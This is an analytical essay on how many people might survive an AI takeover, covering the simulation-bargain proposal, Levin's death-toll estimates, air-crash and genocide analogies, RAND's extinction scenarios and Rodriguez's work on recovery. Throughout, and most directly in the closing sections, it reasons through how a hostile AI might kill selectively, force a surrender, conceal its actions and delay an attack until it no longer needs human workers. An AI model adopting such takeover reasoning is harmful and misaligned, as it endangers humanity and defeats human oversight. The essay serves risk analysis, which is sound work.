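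The simulators would watch what the AI did next. They would give it ten real planets if it spared humans and altered its own code so that neither it nor its successors would ever harm humans. It would have to make this change before it was clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. If it killed humans, or investigated whether its world was real before changing its code, it would get at most a computer to run on.

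An AI that took over the real Earth would then have to wonder whether it was being tested. If sparing people loses it one planet in reality and gains it ten in a simulation, and *s* is the probability that it is in a simulation, it gains on average by sparing them when

10*s* > 1 − *s*

This holds if *s* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The AI would already have bound itself by the time it became confident that its world was real. Rolf Nelson suggested a version of this on an internet message board in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed it in *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

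Soares had argued against some simpler versions of this proposal. He said that if people today tried to simulate a world for an AI, the AI would recognise reality by the far greater computing power available there. Matolcsi agrees, but the simulators in his proposal would have the resources of many galaxies. Soares also argued that a sensible AI ignores threats, because giving in would invite more of them. Matolcsi replies that he is offering a reward, and that even an AI that refused would usually get a comfortable retirement on a server.

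Soares next objected that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that wants paperclips in the real universe. It should care only about the total number of real paperclips it gets across the worlds where it wins and the worlds where humans do. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that reasons consistently, though he suspects the first AI to take over might not reason that way. For a consistent AI, his proposal amounts to acausal trade, in which humans in the worlds where they succeed compensate the AI for sparing humans in the worlds where they fail.

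If humans succeed in a fraction *p* of worlds, each successful world has to give up at least (1 − *p*)/*p* planets to save one planet in every failed world. That is nine planets if *p* is 10 percent and about a million if *p* is one in a million. Either would be a tiny fraction of the resources of a civilisation with billions of galaxies. Such a civilisation could even make up for the three or so galaxies lost to a year's delay if *p* were not too small.

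### Who would pay, and why they would choose us

Soares doubts that *p* is large enough. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He says that someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance is expressing ignorance, and may still believe that nearly all the branches from this point end the same way. If success required 75 quantum events to go right, each with even odds, humans would succeed in only about one branch in 4 × 10^22. The winners could then hardly buy the losers a single star, even if they spent everything they owned.

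Matolcsi sees no reason to count only branches that split off today, because those that split off 200 years ago might contain civilisations that would also want to help. Greenblatt argued that a lucky quantum event 35 years ago could have produced another person as useful as Soares. If Soares believes that his own existence lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, he can't also believe that the chance of success back then was as low as one in 4 × 10^22. Soares agreed that 75 such events could change a great deal over several decades, and mainly disputed how much they could change in the last few years.

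The argument then depends on whether anyone would want to pay. People whose branch split from ours recently might think of our deaths almost as their own, but they would probably have been defeated too. More distant relatives might have survived, but they would have a vast number of lost civilisations to consider saving. Soares asks why anyone would spend resources on humans rather than on giant gold obelisks. An AI in another branch might also outbid them, for instance by offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if our AI turned one into staples. Greenblatt, however, thinks a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to prevent human extinction. He guesses that evolved species control around half of all resources and that many would pay to help others like themselves.

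The winners might also lose interest in keeping the bargain. One commenter doubted that anybody today could bind their descendants, and compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. Soares guessed that people might prefer to use the planets to improve their own universe. Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with Soares's public warnings that AI will kill people's children, if a billionth of the winners' resources could greatly reduce that risk.

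Another commenter pointed out that an AI that killed everyone could later run simulations of its own to reassure its earlier self that ruthlessness would benefit it. Matolcsi answered that an AI that valued every planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain another, while some humans would give up many planets to save Earth.

Matolcsi and Soares then tried to settle the matter with a bet. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that the trade could still work even though the simulators can't know exactly which AIs had won elsewhere. He also accepted that buyers acting on such an agreement would make up more than a negligible share of those who might want humans. He still thinks the proposal is better understood as a sale to nearby aliens, and that it suggests a future that is "weird rather than nice".

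The payers might not need the AI's cooperation. Soares suggests that they could recreate the dead in a simulation in their own part of the universe, which might take fewer resources than paying an AI to spare the originals. Everyone on Earth would still die, and Soares doesn't think it's honest to tell people they won't really die just because someone with their genes and childhood may wake up elsewhere.

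Matolcsi considers his argument a strong case against anyone who is more than 80 percent sure that an AI would kill literally everyone. It makes such confidence harder to justify, since a very small reward could be enough to persuade the AI and nobody on the losing Earth would have to do anything. But the argument works only if the AI takes unseen simulators seriously, and Matolcsi admits that an AI might dismiss them and take the planet. An AI might also want to do something so cruel that no decent simulator would give it planets to do it on.

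### During the fight and afterwards

Humans' threats and labour would matter most while the AI was weak, and would lose their value as it built defences and robots. Rewards that others elsewhere might offer it for sparing humans could matter more once it was secure, but would do little to restrain it while it was still fighting for control.

Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people killed, so an AI that killed half of humanity might lose five planets. But an AI in the real world could reach at least 10^21 stars, so it would gain ten stars on average by raising its chance of victory by one part in 10^20. Matolcsi therefore expects it wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would bomb the United States if that brought it closer to power. Greenblatt thinks even an AI willing to spend a tiny share of its resources on humans could kill hundreds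 of millions of people in the conflict. It could then quickly round up most of the rest and let them choose between being frozen and being killed.

An AI that no longer needed human workers but was not yet secure could kill most of the survivors without losing the whole reward. Matolcsi would give it two planets if any free human population, however small, survived permanently. Aliens who wanted to trade for the species could accept a few thousand people, or scans of them. Such offers are therefore a better reason to leave some humans alive than to spare billions.

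## How the fight itself affects the number of survivors

Bargains and promised rewards restrain an AI least while it could still lose, so the fight itself could determine how many people are left to be spared.

John Clark Levin, a researcher on the future of AI, argued in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt that a superintelligence will probably either kill very few people or drive humanity extinct. He thinks outcomes in between, such as a collapse that some people survive, are rare.

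### Levin's figures

Levin's estimates cover every way the arrival of superintelligence could go, including futures without a takeover.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny captive remnant lives on | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

He adds that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure follows if "takeover" means the first two rows, which add up to 37 percent, and if the middle row averages half of humanity killed:

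(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) / 37 ≈ 89%

The guess that an average of half are killed in the middle row has little effect on the result. An average of 30 percent would give a result of 85 percent, and an average of 70 percent would give 94 percent.

The definition of takeover matters far more. An AI that seized all power and killed almost nobody would belong in the last row, alongside futures in which AI does what its developers wanted. Levin's calculation leaves that row out, so it excludes nearly bloodless takeovers. If such takeovers made up 10 of the row's 63 percentage points, the average death toll of a takeover would fall to about 70 percent. If they made up 29, it would fall to 50 percent, which is Greenblatt's guess. The middle row may also include wars that humanity won with terrible loss of life, which are not takeovers.

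The first row combines two different endings. If an AI kept 100,000 people in an enclosure, they would be disempowered, but Levin counts them with the extinct. His figures therefore don't show how likely extinction is after a takeover. They also don't cover a war that killed 99.5 percent of people and left 40 million scattered in the ruins, which would be a severe case of collapse with survival. Those survivors would be too few for the middle row and would not be captives.

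Even on Levin's numbers, the middle row makes up 8 of the 37 points, or more than a fifth of what he calls takeovers.

### Whether resistance leads to extermination

Levin first argues that people would fight back. He doubts that billions of people would lose control peacefully and then stand by while an expanding industry killed them. People who saw that the oceans were going to boil would resist desperately. Either they would beat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. For billions to die passively, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost at once. It would also have to care enough about people to choose a gentler and probably less efficient way of taking power, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards.

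A short calculation shows how specific this attitude is. As before, *s* is the share of its long-run resources an AI would give up to keep people alive, and *c* is the share it would lose by sparing them during its expansion, about one in 60 billion for a month's delay. Let *d* be the amount by which mass killing would raise its chance of winning the fight. If the AI gets all those resources by winning and none by losing, it kills to win when *d* is greater than *s*, and lets its expansion kill people when *c* is greater than *s*.

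A gentle takeover followed by billions of incidental deaths requires *d* < *s* < *c*. The AI would have to care about humans less than one part in 60 billion, and killing them would have to help it even less than that. Levin is right that this range is narrow.

But billions could also die in the opposite order, if an AI killed them to win and then spared the rest. This requires *c* < *s* < *d*. If mass killing raised the AI's chance of victory by one percentage point, any *s* between one in 60 billion and one in 100 would meet this condition. The top of that range is 600 million times the bottom, so the AI's attitude would not have to be finely balanced.

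This AI would also have to stop before it had killed everyone. It might, because it would gain most of its military advantage by destroying armies, governments and the factories that supply them, and very little by hunting down the last farmers. Levin doubts that many survivors would be harmless enough for an AI to tolerate them permanently. Christiano estimates that a secure civilisation could guard humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. That answers Levin's doubt for an AI that has fully won, but less well for one that is still insecure after the fighting.

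### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

Mass killing can't raise an AI's chance of winning by more than the chance it would otherwise lose. An AI with a 60 percent chance of winning without mass killing could gain up to 40 percentage points from it. An AI with a 99.9999 percent chance could gain at most one in a million, so if it valued people's survival even slightly more than a millionth as much as winning, it would have no reason to kill them to improve its odds.

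This is why Greenblatt and Christiano both expect a weaker AI to be more dangerous to people during the fight, even though it is less likely to win. In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says a weak AI might threaten mass killing to make people back down, and then carry out the threat. It might also have no way to ensure people were harmless except by killing them. A very powerful AI could protect itself by other means.

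In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that the fight could kill most people or almost nobody. Leaving aside worlds where industrial expansion causes extinction, he guesses that the struggle for power would kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Extinction accounts for 5 of those 25 percentage points. The other 20 come from fights that leave survivors, which would kill about 21 percent of people on average, or 1.7 billion. In Levin's calculation, by contrast, nearly nine tenths of the expected deaths come from the scenario in which almost nobody is left.

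An average death toll of 21 percent could reflect a one-in-four chance of killing 84 percent of humanity, with hardly any deaths otherwise, rather than a typical fight that kills a fifth. So Greenblatt could accept that outcomes fall into two clusters, one with few deaths and one with very many. He and Levin disagree about whether the deadlier outcomes would usually kill everyone. Under Soares's post, Greenblatt first called it unlikely that a war between AIs and humanity would kill more than 99 percent of people, but later changed "unlikely" to "unclear".

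A weaker AI would also depend more on human workers and allies, so it could hardly release a disease that would kill them. It might kill selectively, attacking the countries that resisted and protecting those that cooperated. That would produce the intermediate death toll that Levin considers rare.

Levin's argument treats an AI's defeat as the good outcome, but the AI might kill hundreds of millions of people before it is defeated. Greenblatt notes that this would be more likely with many rogue AIs, because only one of them needs to benefit from a pandemic. If each of 20 AIs independently had a 5 percent chance of benefiting, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did.

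One commenter under Soares's post argued that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity might well be unable to do it, so in many scenarios with an all-powerful AI, humanity would already have survived a failed attack by a weaker one. That attack might leave the survivors better prepared for the next AI, or it might ruin their hospitals and armies and so help the next AI succeed.

### Defences that fail all at once

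Levin also argues that a complex system, such as a body, a power grid or a society, can compensate for damage up to some limit, beyond which losses rise suddenly. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories hold deaths down until patients overwhelm them, and Levin thinks the death rate can then rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then the massacres begin. Levin expects humanity's armies, hospitals, electricity and supply chains either to hold against a hostile superintelligence or to fail together. If they failed, engineered diseases or self-assembling robots could spread unchecked.

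This is a good reason to expect deaths to jump once defences fail, but it doesn't show that everyone would die. A disease that kills 2 percent of its victims with hospital care and 20 percent without it becomes ten times deadlier when the hospitals close, but four fifths of its victims still survive. Losing electricity and trade would also harm a city that imports all its food far more than a farming village. For collapse to end in extinction, Levin's argument requires an AI that keeps killing after organised resistance has ended, or a weapon that does so without further orders.

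### What airliner accidents show

Levin also argues that killing about half of humanity would require an unlikely match between an AI's power and its intentions. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around 35 or 50 percent, because only a small range of speeds and angles produces forces that only some passengers survive.

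Air accident figures from the US National Transportation Safety Board can test this. Its *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001) covers 568 accidents between 1983 and 2000, of which 71 killed someone on board. More than 80 percent of the occupants survived in 528 of the accidents, and 20 percent or fewer survived in 34. Only six accidents fell in between.

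A longer list, the NTSB's *Accidents Involving Passenger Fatalities*, gives how many passengers died and how many survived in each of 49 cases from 1982 to 2009.

| Share of passengers killed | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 15 |
| 20% to 80% | 5 |
| Over 80%, with survivors | 6 |
| All | 23 |

Levin remembered the pattern correctly. But his middle row for humanity runs from 1 to 99 percent, and by that standard 20 of the 49 cases belong in the middle. At least one passenger survived in six of the 29 cases that killed more than 80 percent. Survivors too few to change a death toll much matter more in a war than in a crash, because a few thousand could keep humanity from going extinct.

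A deeper problem with the analogy is that everyone on an airliner is in the same crash, while people live on every continent and a war could go differently in each region. If 100 airliners crashed separately, each with an even chance of killing everyone or nobody aboard, every crash would be extreme, but the total toll would be between 40 and 60 percent about 95 times out of 100. Similarly, only five of the NTSB's 26 most serious accidents had survival rates between 20 and 80 percent, but the 26 accidents together killed 44 percent of the 2,739 people involved.

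Levin's conclusion depends on whether people would all live or die together. They would if a single process reached everyone, as the waste heat from unlimited industrial expansion would. The fates of different groups would be more independent if the AI fought with different weapons in different places, or if some countries surrendered and others didn't.

Unlike a crash, an AI also has aims and can choose when to stop. Levin points out that, within a few decades of Hiroshima, humans could destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over, and he expects a superintelligence to acquire a similar excess of killing power. But no country has used a nuclear weapon on a city since 1945. The more power an AI had to spare, the more the death toll would depend on what it wanted, and nobody knows how often an AI would want some people dead and others alive.

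Intention does seem to matter in air disasters. Six of the 23 cases that killed every passenger were deliberate: the four hijackings of 11 September 2001, the Lockerbie bombing in 1988, and a murder-suicide over California in 1987. But when a bomb exploded aboard a TWA jet near Athens in 1986, it killed four passengers and the other 110 survived.

### An irrational attacker

Levin's last argument is that a rogue AI may be less rational than people tend to assume. He thinks that when current AI systems defy humans, they are usually acting out a deluded or malicious persona, and he expects some of this behavior to persist in more capable systems. For example, an AI might run a physics experiment, get a result that upset its understanding of reality, and set out to kill everyone, even though doing so would be very harmful and risky for the AI itself.

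If that happened, the AI would not be weighing gains and losses, so the fact that it would lose little by sparing humanity would protect nobody. This possibility weakens any argument that relies on an AI calculating carefully, but it supports extinction better than it supports two separate clusters of outcomes. A deluded AI could also lose a war it should have won, abandon the killing halfway through, or fixate on one country, so instability makes every outcome harder to predict, including the intermediate ones.

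### War between AIs

Christiano thinks conflict among AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Such a conflict would change the calculation for every AI involved. An AI at war with an equal might lose unless it seized land and power stations that people depend on. In the earlier example of two equal AIs, the one that paused alone for a month lost a sixth of everything, so its *c* is one in six instead of one in 60 billion. To spare people, it would have to care about them enough to give up a sixth of the universe, and an AI that cared that much would hardly count as misaligned.

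In a race of this kind, an AI that killed people to win might have no survivors left to spare. By the time one AI had won, or the rivals had agreed to stop, their industries might already have made Earth unlivable. This is a stronger argument for extinction than Levin's, and it doesn't rely on human resistance.

Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for a long race of this kind. A commenter on his post thought there might well be several competing groups of AIs, though he put the chance at no more than 80 percent. He expected these groups to cooperate in disempowering humanity and then settle their own conflicts, so people would seem to face a single opponent. He pointed out that colonial powers, and even members of the same conquistador expedition, fought each other constantly while conquering other peoples.

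Rivalry between AIs could also save some people for a time, if each AI wanted human workers or allies. But each AI would then have a reason to kill the people working for its rival.

### Conquests and genocides

Stronger powers have often attacked weaker ones, and usually left survivors. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec capital in 1521 with a few hundred Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities. The Spanish Crown rewarded the Tlaxcalans with privileges that lasted for centuries, so being useful to the conqueror protected them from deliberate attack, though not from smallpox. By common estimates, the population of the Americas fell by about 90 percent in the century or so after 1492, mostly from disease, but millions of people were still alive at the end.

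Genocide is a closer comparison if the AI wants to eliminate people. *The long-term health consequences of genocide* gives the share of the target population killed or otherwise affected in five cases.

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Jews in Nazi-controlled Europe | 78% |
| Armenians in Turkey | 75% |
| Tutsi in Rwanda | 70% |
| Population of Cambodia | 21–33% |
| Romani people in Europe | 25% |

All five would fall in Levin's middle row. These totals also don't show how much death rates can differ between groups within a single campaign. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly all the Vietnamese who had stayed in Cambodia, about half of the Chinese minority, and a much smaller share of rural Khmer.

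The figures are less reassuring than they look, because in most of these cases somebody stopped the killers. Allied armies ended the murder of Jews and Roma, a rebel army ended the genocide in Rwanda, and Vietnamese troops overthrew the Khmer Rouge. Many others survived by crossing a border. If an AI defeated all of humanity, survivors would have no other army to rescue them and no border to cross. The study also covers only events since 1904, so it leaves out small peoples who disappeared entirely in earlier centuries.

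The German war in South-West Africa, now Namibia, is a better test because no outside army intervened. The Herero rose against German rule in 1904, and General Lothar von Trotha declared that his troops would drive out or shoot every one of them. According to PBS's *Worse Than War*, the Germans wanted to eliminate the Herero and considered expulsion and mass killing equally good ways to do it. The Nama rebelled the following year and fought as guerrillas for two years. The Holocaust Explained, an educational website, puts the dead at 50,000 to 65,000 Herero and 10,000 Nama. The usual estimate of the Herero population before the war is about 80,000.

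Resistance led to an attempt at extermination, as Levin predicts, but thousands of Herero survived. The government in Berlin withdrew von Trotha's order within months, and the colonists wanted labourers. They put captured Herero to forced labour in camps where between 47 and 74 percent of prisoners died. An AI with robots would not need labourers, and no government could order it to stop. It also couldn't expel people from a planet it wanted for itself, so it could only kill or confine them.

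### What humans did to other species

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff looks for precedents beyond human history. He collects reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, and starts his estimates from how often those events ended badly. Depending on how he combines the classes, he estimates the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between one in 10,000 and one in six, and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control at between 5 and 60 percent.

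In these precedents, losing control of resources is far more common than extinction. But the figures describe what might follow the arrival of superhuman AI, including futures in which it never takes over. Dividing the extinction range by the resource range also wouldn't give the chance of extinction after a takeover, because the resource range is a share of resources, not a probability.

One of Freitas-Groff's reference classes is more relevant to the question. About half of all species of very large animals, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out shortly after humans reached their part of the world. Freitas-Groff divides this figure by eight to get about 6 percent, because there are eight living species of great ape and he knows of no other that has caused an extinction. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate instead gives a tenth of a percent.

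The division makes sense for estimating how much harm a newly intelligent species tends to do. But once an AI has won, humans are the only relevant precedent among the apes, because gorillas never took over. The undivided figure of one half is then the better starting point, though still a rough one. Freitas-Groff's measure for all mammals, based on the species now at risk, projects that 16 percent will be extinct within a century, so the answer depends heavily on whether people are more like mammoths or the average mammal. Humans are large and breed slowly, as mammoths did, but they are far more numerous and live almost everywhere.

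Freitas-Groff admits that hunting and disease, which killed many of these animals, may have little to do with how an AI would affect people. He leans slightly towards thinking the estimates from other species are too low, because an AI might be far more intelligent in absolute terms than any animal has been. But people may get to design the AI, while mammoths had no part in designing humans.

His data on invasive species suggest that the harm a newcomer does depends on how it lives. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no measurable effect.

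Counts of extinct species don't show whether death tolls cluster at the extremes, because a species with ten members left is recorded as surviving. Hunters reduced the American bison, for example, from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand in the nineteenth century, before a small number of people who cared about the species protected the rest. The bison would fall outside Levin's middle row because far more than 99 percent of them died, even though the species still exists.

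## Scenario studies of whether every human could be killed

Like the bison, humanity might recover from a few thousand survivors, so an attack that killed 99.99 percent of the world could still fall short of extinction. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that made its name in nuclear strategy, has studied whether an AI could finish the job. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon set aside mass death and the collapse of society and asked only about the death of every human being. They did not ask whether an AI would attempt this, only whether it could succeed, as Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

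### RAND's three scenarios

The team tried to refute the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing counterexample would be enough, and the team looked for one in nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

Nuclear war looked the least likely to kill everyone. Existing safeguards would keep an AI from launching the weapons. Even if it fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter (cold caused by soot from burning cities blocking sunlight).

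Both reasons could weaken. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the RAND team said only that the safeguards would hold "at present" and warned that this could change if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions. The second reason assumes arsenals of today's size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and that a vastly larger industry could build vastly larger arsenals. A catastrophic nuclear winter, which seems unlikely with present stockpiles, would then be much more likely.

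Vermeer's team considered disease a plausible extinction threat, though they couldn't determine how likely it was. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Communities would also isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to reach them by some other means.

Warming from carbon dioxide alone would not make people extinct, because they could move towards the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle leave them nowhere to go. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND's researchers called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis. It came closer to refuting the hypothesis than any other scenario, but the researchers found it unclear what an AI would contribute.

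Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be immensely hard but not impossible, and that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

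If it lacked any of these, the team concluded, its attempt would fail.

Other work is gloomier but less informative about whether anyone would survive. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that in October 2026 a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as two threats that could cause extinction within 75 years, though with low probability. The commission's main measure was the number of healthy years of life that each threat could take away. Among people now alive, the death of 99.99 percent and the death of everyone differ by only a hundredth of a percent on that measure. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes futures in which "all or almost all humans are killed". That category is reasonable for people who want to prevent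 such futures, but it leaves open RAND's question of whether every human could be killed.

### How few people would be enough

The most detailed case for survivors comes from outside the study of AI. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez considered catastrophes in which the world's governments and its food, water and power systems collapsed. She thought extinction within a generation was exceedingly unlikely if the catastrophe killed 50 percent of people, very unlikely if it killed 90 percent and fairly unlikely if it killed 99.99 percent.

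She expects survivors to live at first on what the dead leave behind. Four billion survivors would exhaust the remaining food within several months to a year, and she expects them to fight over it. A few hundred million could live on it for up to a decade. For 800,000 people the stocks would in theory last at least 50 years, but the food would spoil long before they finished it. Survivors could use this time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers and already know much of this.

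Nuclear winter would make that harder, but not equally everywhere. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5 to 10 °C in the Southern. The cold would last ten years at most. Rodriguez expects farming to remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and Central Africa.

There is historical evidence on both sides. Humans lived for many thousands of years without any modern system. But fit and well-supplied European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find food there. The more than one hundred men of the Franklin expedition died stranded in the Arctic, near Inuit who knew how to hunt in the same conditions. Rodriguez found most of the knowledge the explorers had lacked in a popular survival handbook. But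 reading about seal hunting on sea ice doesn't make someone able to do it, and Rodriguez names the difficulty of learning such skills as her biggest uncertainty.

Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at between 100 and 1,000. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But a population with enough genetic diversity could still starve or die in an epidemic. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, give a figure as low as 300. These numbers are compatible because a group that could recover may still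 be unlikely to.

Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because survivors would live in separate groups with different fates. If each of *N* groups independently has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^*N*. With eight million survivors, that chance depends on how many groups they form.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
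| 1,000 | 8,000 | 1 in 10^35 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The alarming figures in the lower rows depend on the assumption that a million people have a 99 percent chance of leaving no survivors, which Rodriguez finds implausible.

In *The Precipice*, Ord reached similar conclusions about war and collapse. He noted that civilisation had arisen independently at least seven times, and that survivors of a collapse would have crops, livestock and salvaged materials that the first founders lacked. He also thought New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could come through a nuclear winter with most of their technology. Yet he plainly did not think this resilience would protect people equally well from AI, since he put the risk from misaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten and the risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand. These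 are estimates of existential catastrophe, which includes futures where people live on with their prospects permanently ruined, though *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists them as chances of extinction.

There is little research on recovery. Rodriguez reports spending from under an hour to about ten hours on each question, yet 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* introduces her as possibly the person who has spent the most time on the subject. She calls her estimates a first step, and she excludes extinction through a second catastrophe or after centuries of stagnation.

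### A cause that does not go away

An AI that had won would be an obvious second catastrophe for any survivors. Once a war or plague subsides, survivors' surroundings begin to improve. Warheads run out, soot falls from the sky, and a disease dies out when there are no new people to infect. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, from the educational site AISafety.info, accepts that remote populations could live through a nuclear or biological attack, and that an AI might not bother to pursue them. But it compares a superintelligence to a technological civilisation, whose effects aren't limited by a blast radius or by people becoming immune. If the AI's industry kept growing, its effects on the air, sunlight and temperature would eventually reach people in even the remotest valley.

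This undermines the assumption behind Rodriguez's table, since a change to the whole planet reaches every group. Let *r* be the chance that some common cause kills every group. The chance of extinction becomes

*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.99^*N*

If *r* is 10 percent, the figure in the first row of the table rises from one in 10^35 to 10 percent, and dividing the survivors into more groups doesn't reduce it. Rodriguez warned that correlation between groups, from things like nuclear winter and the shared psychological effects of disaster, would make her calculations too optimistic. Those are mild compared with an AI that can look for people everywhere at once.

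Whether a scenario ends in extinction also depends on how many years it covers. Suppose the AI's activities give the last survivors a 10 percent chance of dying out in each decade. A ten-year scenario would probably end with them alive, but their chance of lasting 300 years, the limit in Greenblatt's definition of extinction, is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. At 1 percent a decade, it would be 74 percent. People recovering from a war would expect the risk to fall as they multiplied and relearned old skills, but people living beside an AI whose industry was growing would have to expect it to rise.

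A small group of survivors couldn't outgrow the superintelligence. At 1 percent a year, 300 people would take about 1,700 years to become eight billion. If the superintelligence's industry started at humanity's present level and doubled every year, it would make the Earth too hot for the survivors in little more than a decade.

None of this applies if the AI stops before killing everyone. According to AISafety.info, that could happen if, for example, people halted the AI partway through its takeover, or if it cared a little about them or had made some sort of deal. The survivors could then recover much as Rodriguez describes, but only for as long as the AI left them alone.

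### The attacker RAND had in mind

RAND's scenarios are mostly about an AI attacking a world that humans still run. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected that those who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. Instead, they show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. The group argued that, at the same ratio, the whole world would surrender after about a million deaths, and that an AI in control could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

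The Dutch comparison somewhat overstates how easily an AI could force a surrender. The Dutch army had already been losing for several days, and most people in the Netherlands could expect to survive an occupation. People who foresaw their own extermination would have less reason to surrender, as Levin argues. The occupation that followed supports the Observatory's case better than the surrender does. The occupiers deported and murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, which they could hardly have done while still fighting for the territory.

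A commenter replied that even a rogue AI has limited tools, and that RAND's critics should describe a strategy that would work. Another answered that control makes killing easier whatever the tools are, and that an AI in control would not need to hurry because it might have billions of years. Asking for an example is fair when the question is whether an AI could win, but less so once it has won, because industrial expansion is an example of such a strategy and requires neither secrecy nor a special weapon.

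An AI that has taken over already meets one of RAND's four requirements, control of physical systems, and may not need two others. It doesn't need to hide its actions from people who can't stop it, and it doesn't need the objective of killing anyone if its waste heat will do so anyway. Vermeer's claim that extinction could not happen by accident is convincing for an AI that must secretly manufacture something dangerous while governments are watching, but it doesn't apply to an AI that governments can no longer stop.

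In RAND's study, Vermeer mentions gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and he recognises that an AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse. But the study treats this need to persist as one more obstacle for the attacker, and doesn't examine an AI that has overcome it and goes on building for decades. Its results are therefore good evidence that a single attack would probably leave survivors, but weak evidence about whether those survivors would still have descendants a century later.

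### Machines that still need people

RAND's remaining requirement, that the AI must be able to run without human maintainers, is the most serious one for a superintelligence. In RAND's scenario of a drone-borne pandemic, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Computers need electricity, power stations need fuel and repairs, and the mines, railways and factories that supply them all need workers. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each has more than 100,000 parts.

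Humanity survives if any one of its scattered groups survives, but an AI that had to run its industry without people could fail if any one essential part stopped. Suppose the AI depends on 20 industries, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of continuing without people. The chance that all 20 continue is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. Raising each industry's chance to 99 percent gives 82 percent. Automating most of an economy is therefore not enough if a few essential jobs still require people.

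The AI could stockpile spare parts, but they would eventually run out. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and it couldn't make more, it would have about a third of them left after ten years and half a percent after fifty. Rodriguez's farmers wouldn't need chips and might be doing fairly well by then.

This calculation overstates the AI's difficulty, because the AI wouldn't have to preserve the whole world economy. It could run on fewer computers, redesign its chips so that simpler factories could make them, or keep some industrial regions intact and feed the people who worked there. Nobody knows how small an industry could be and still maintain and expand itself without human labour. A superintelligence would be far better than people at working this out and at designing the missing machines, but it would still have to build them with whatever tools and workers it had left.

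### Waiting, or striking too early

An AI that understood its dependence on humans would have a strong reason to wait before attacking. Waiting a year would lose it only about one five-billionth of its long-run resources, while attacking early might leave it with a ruined power grid and nobody to repair it. Meanwhile, companies automating their mines and factories for profit would be removing that dependence, which is its main weakness.

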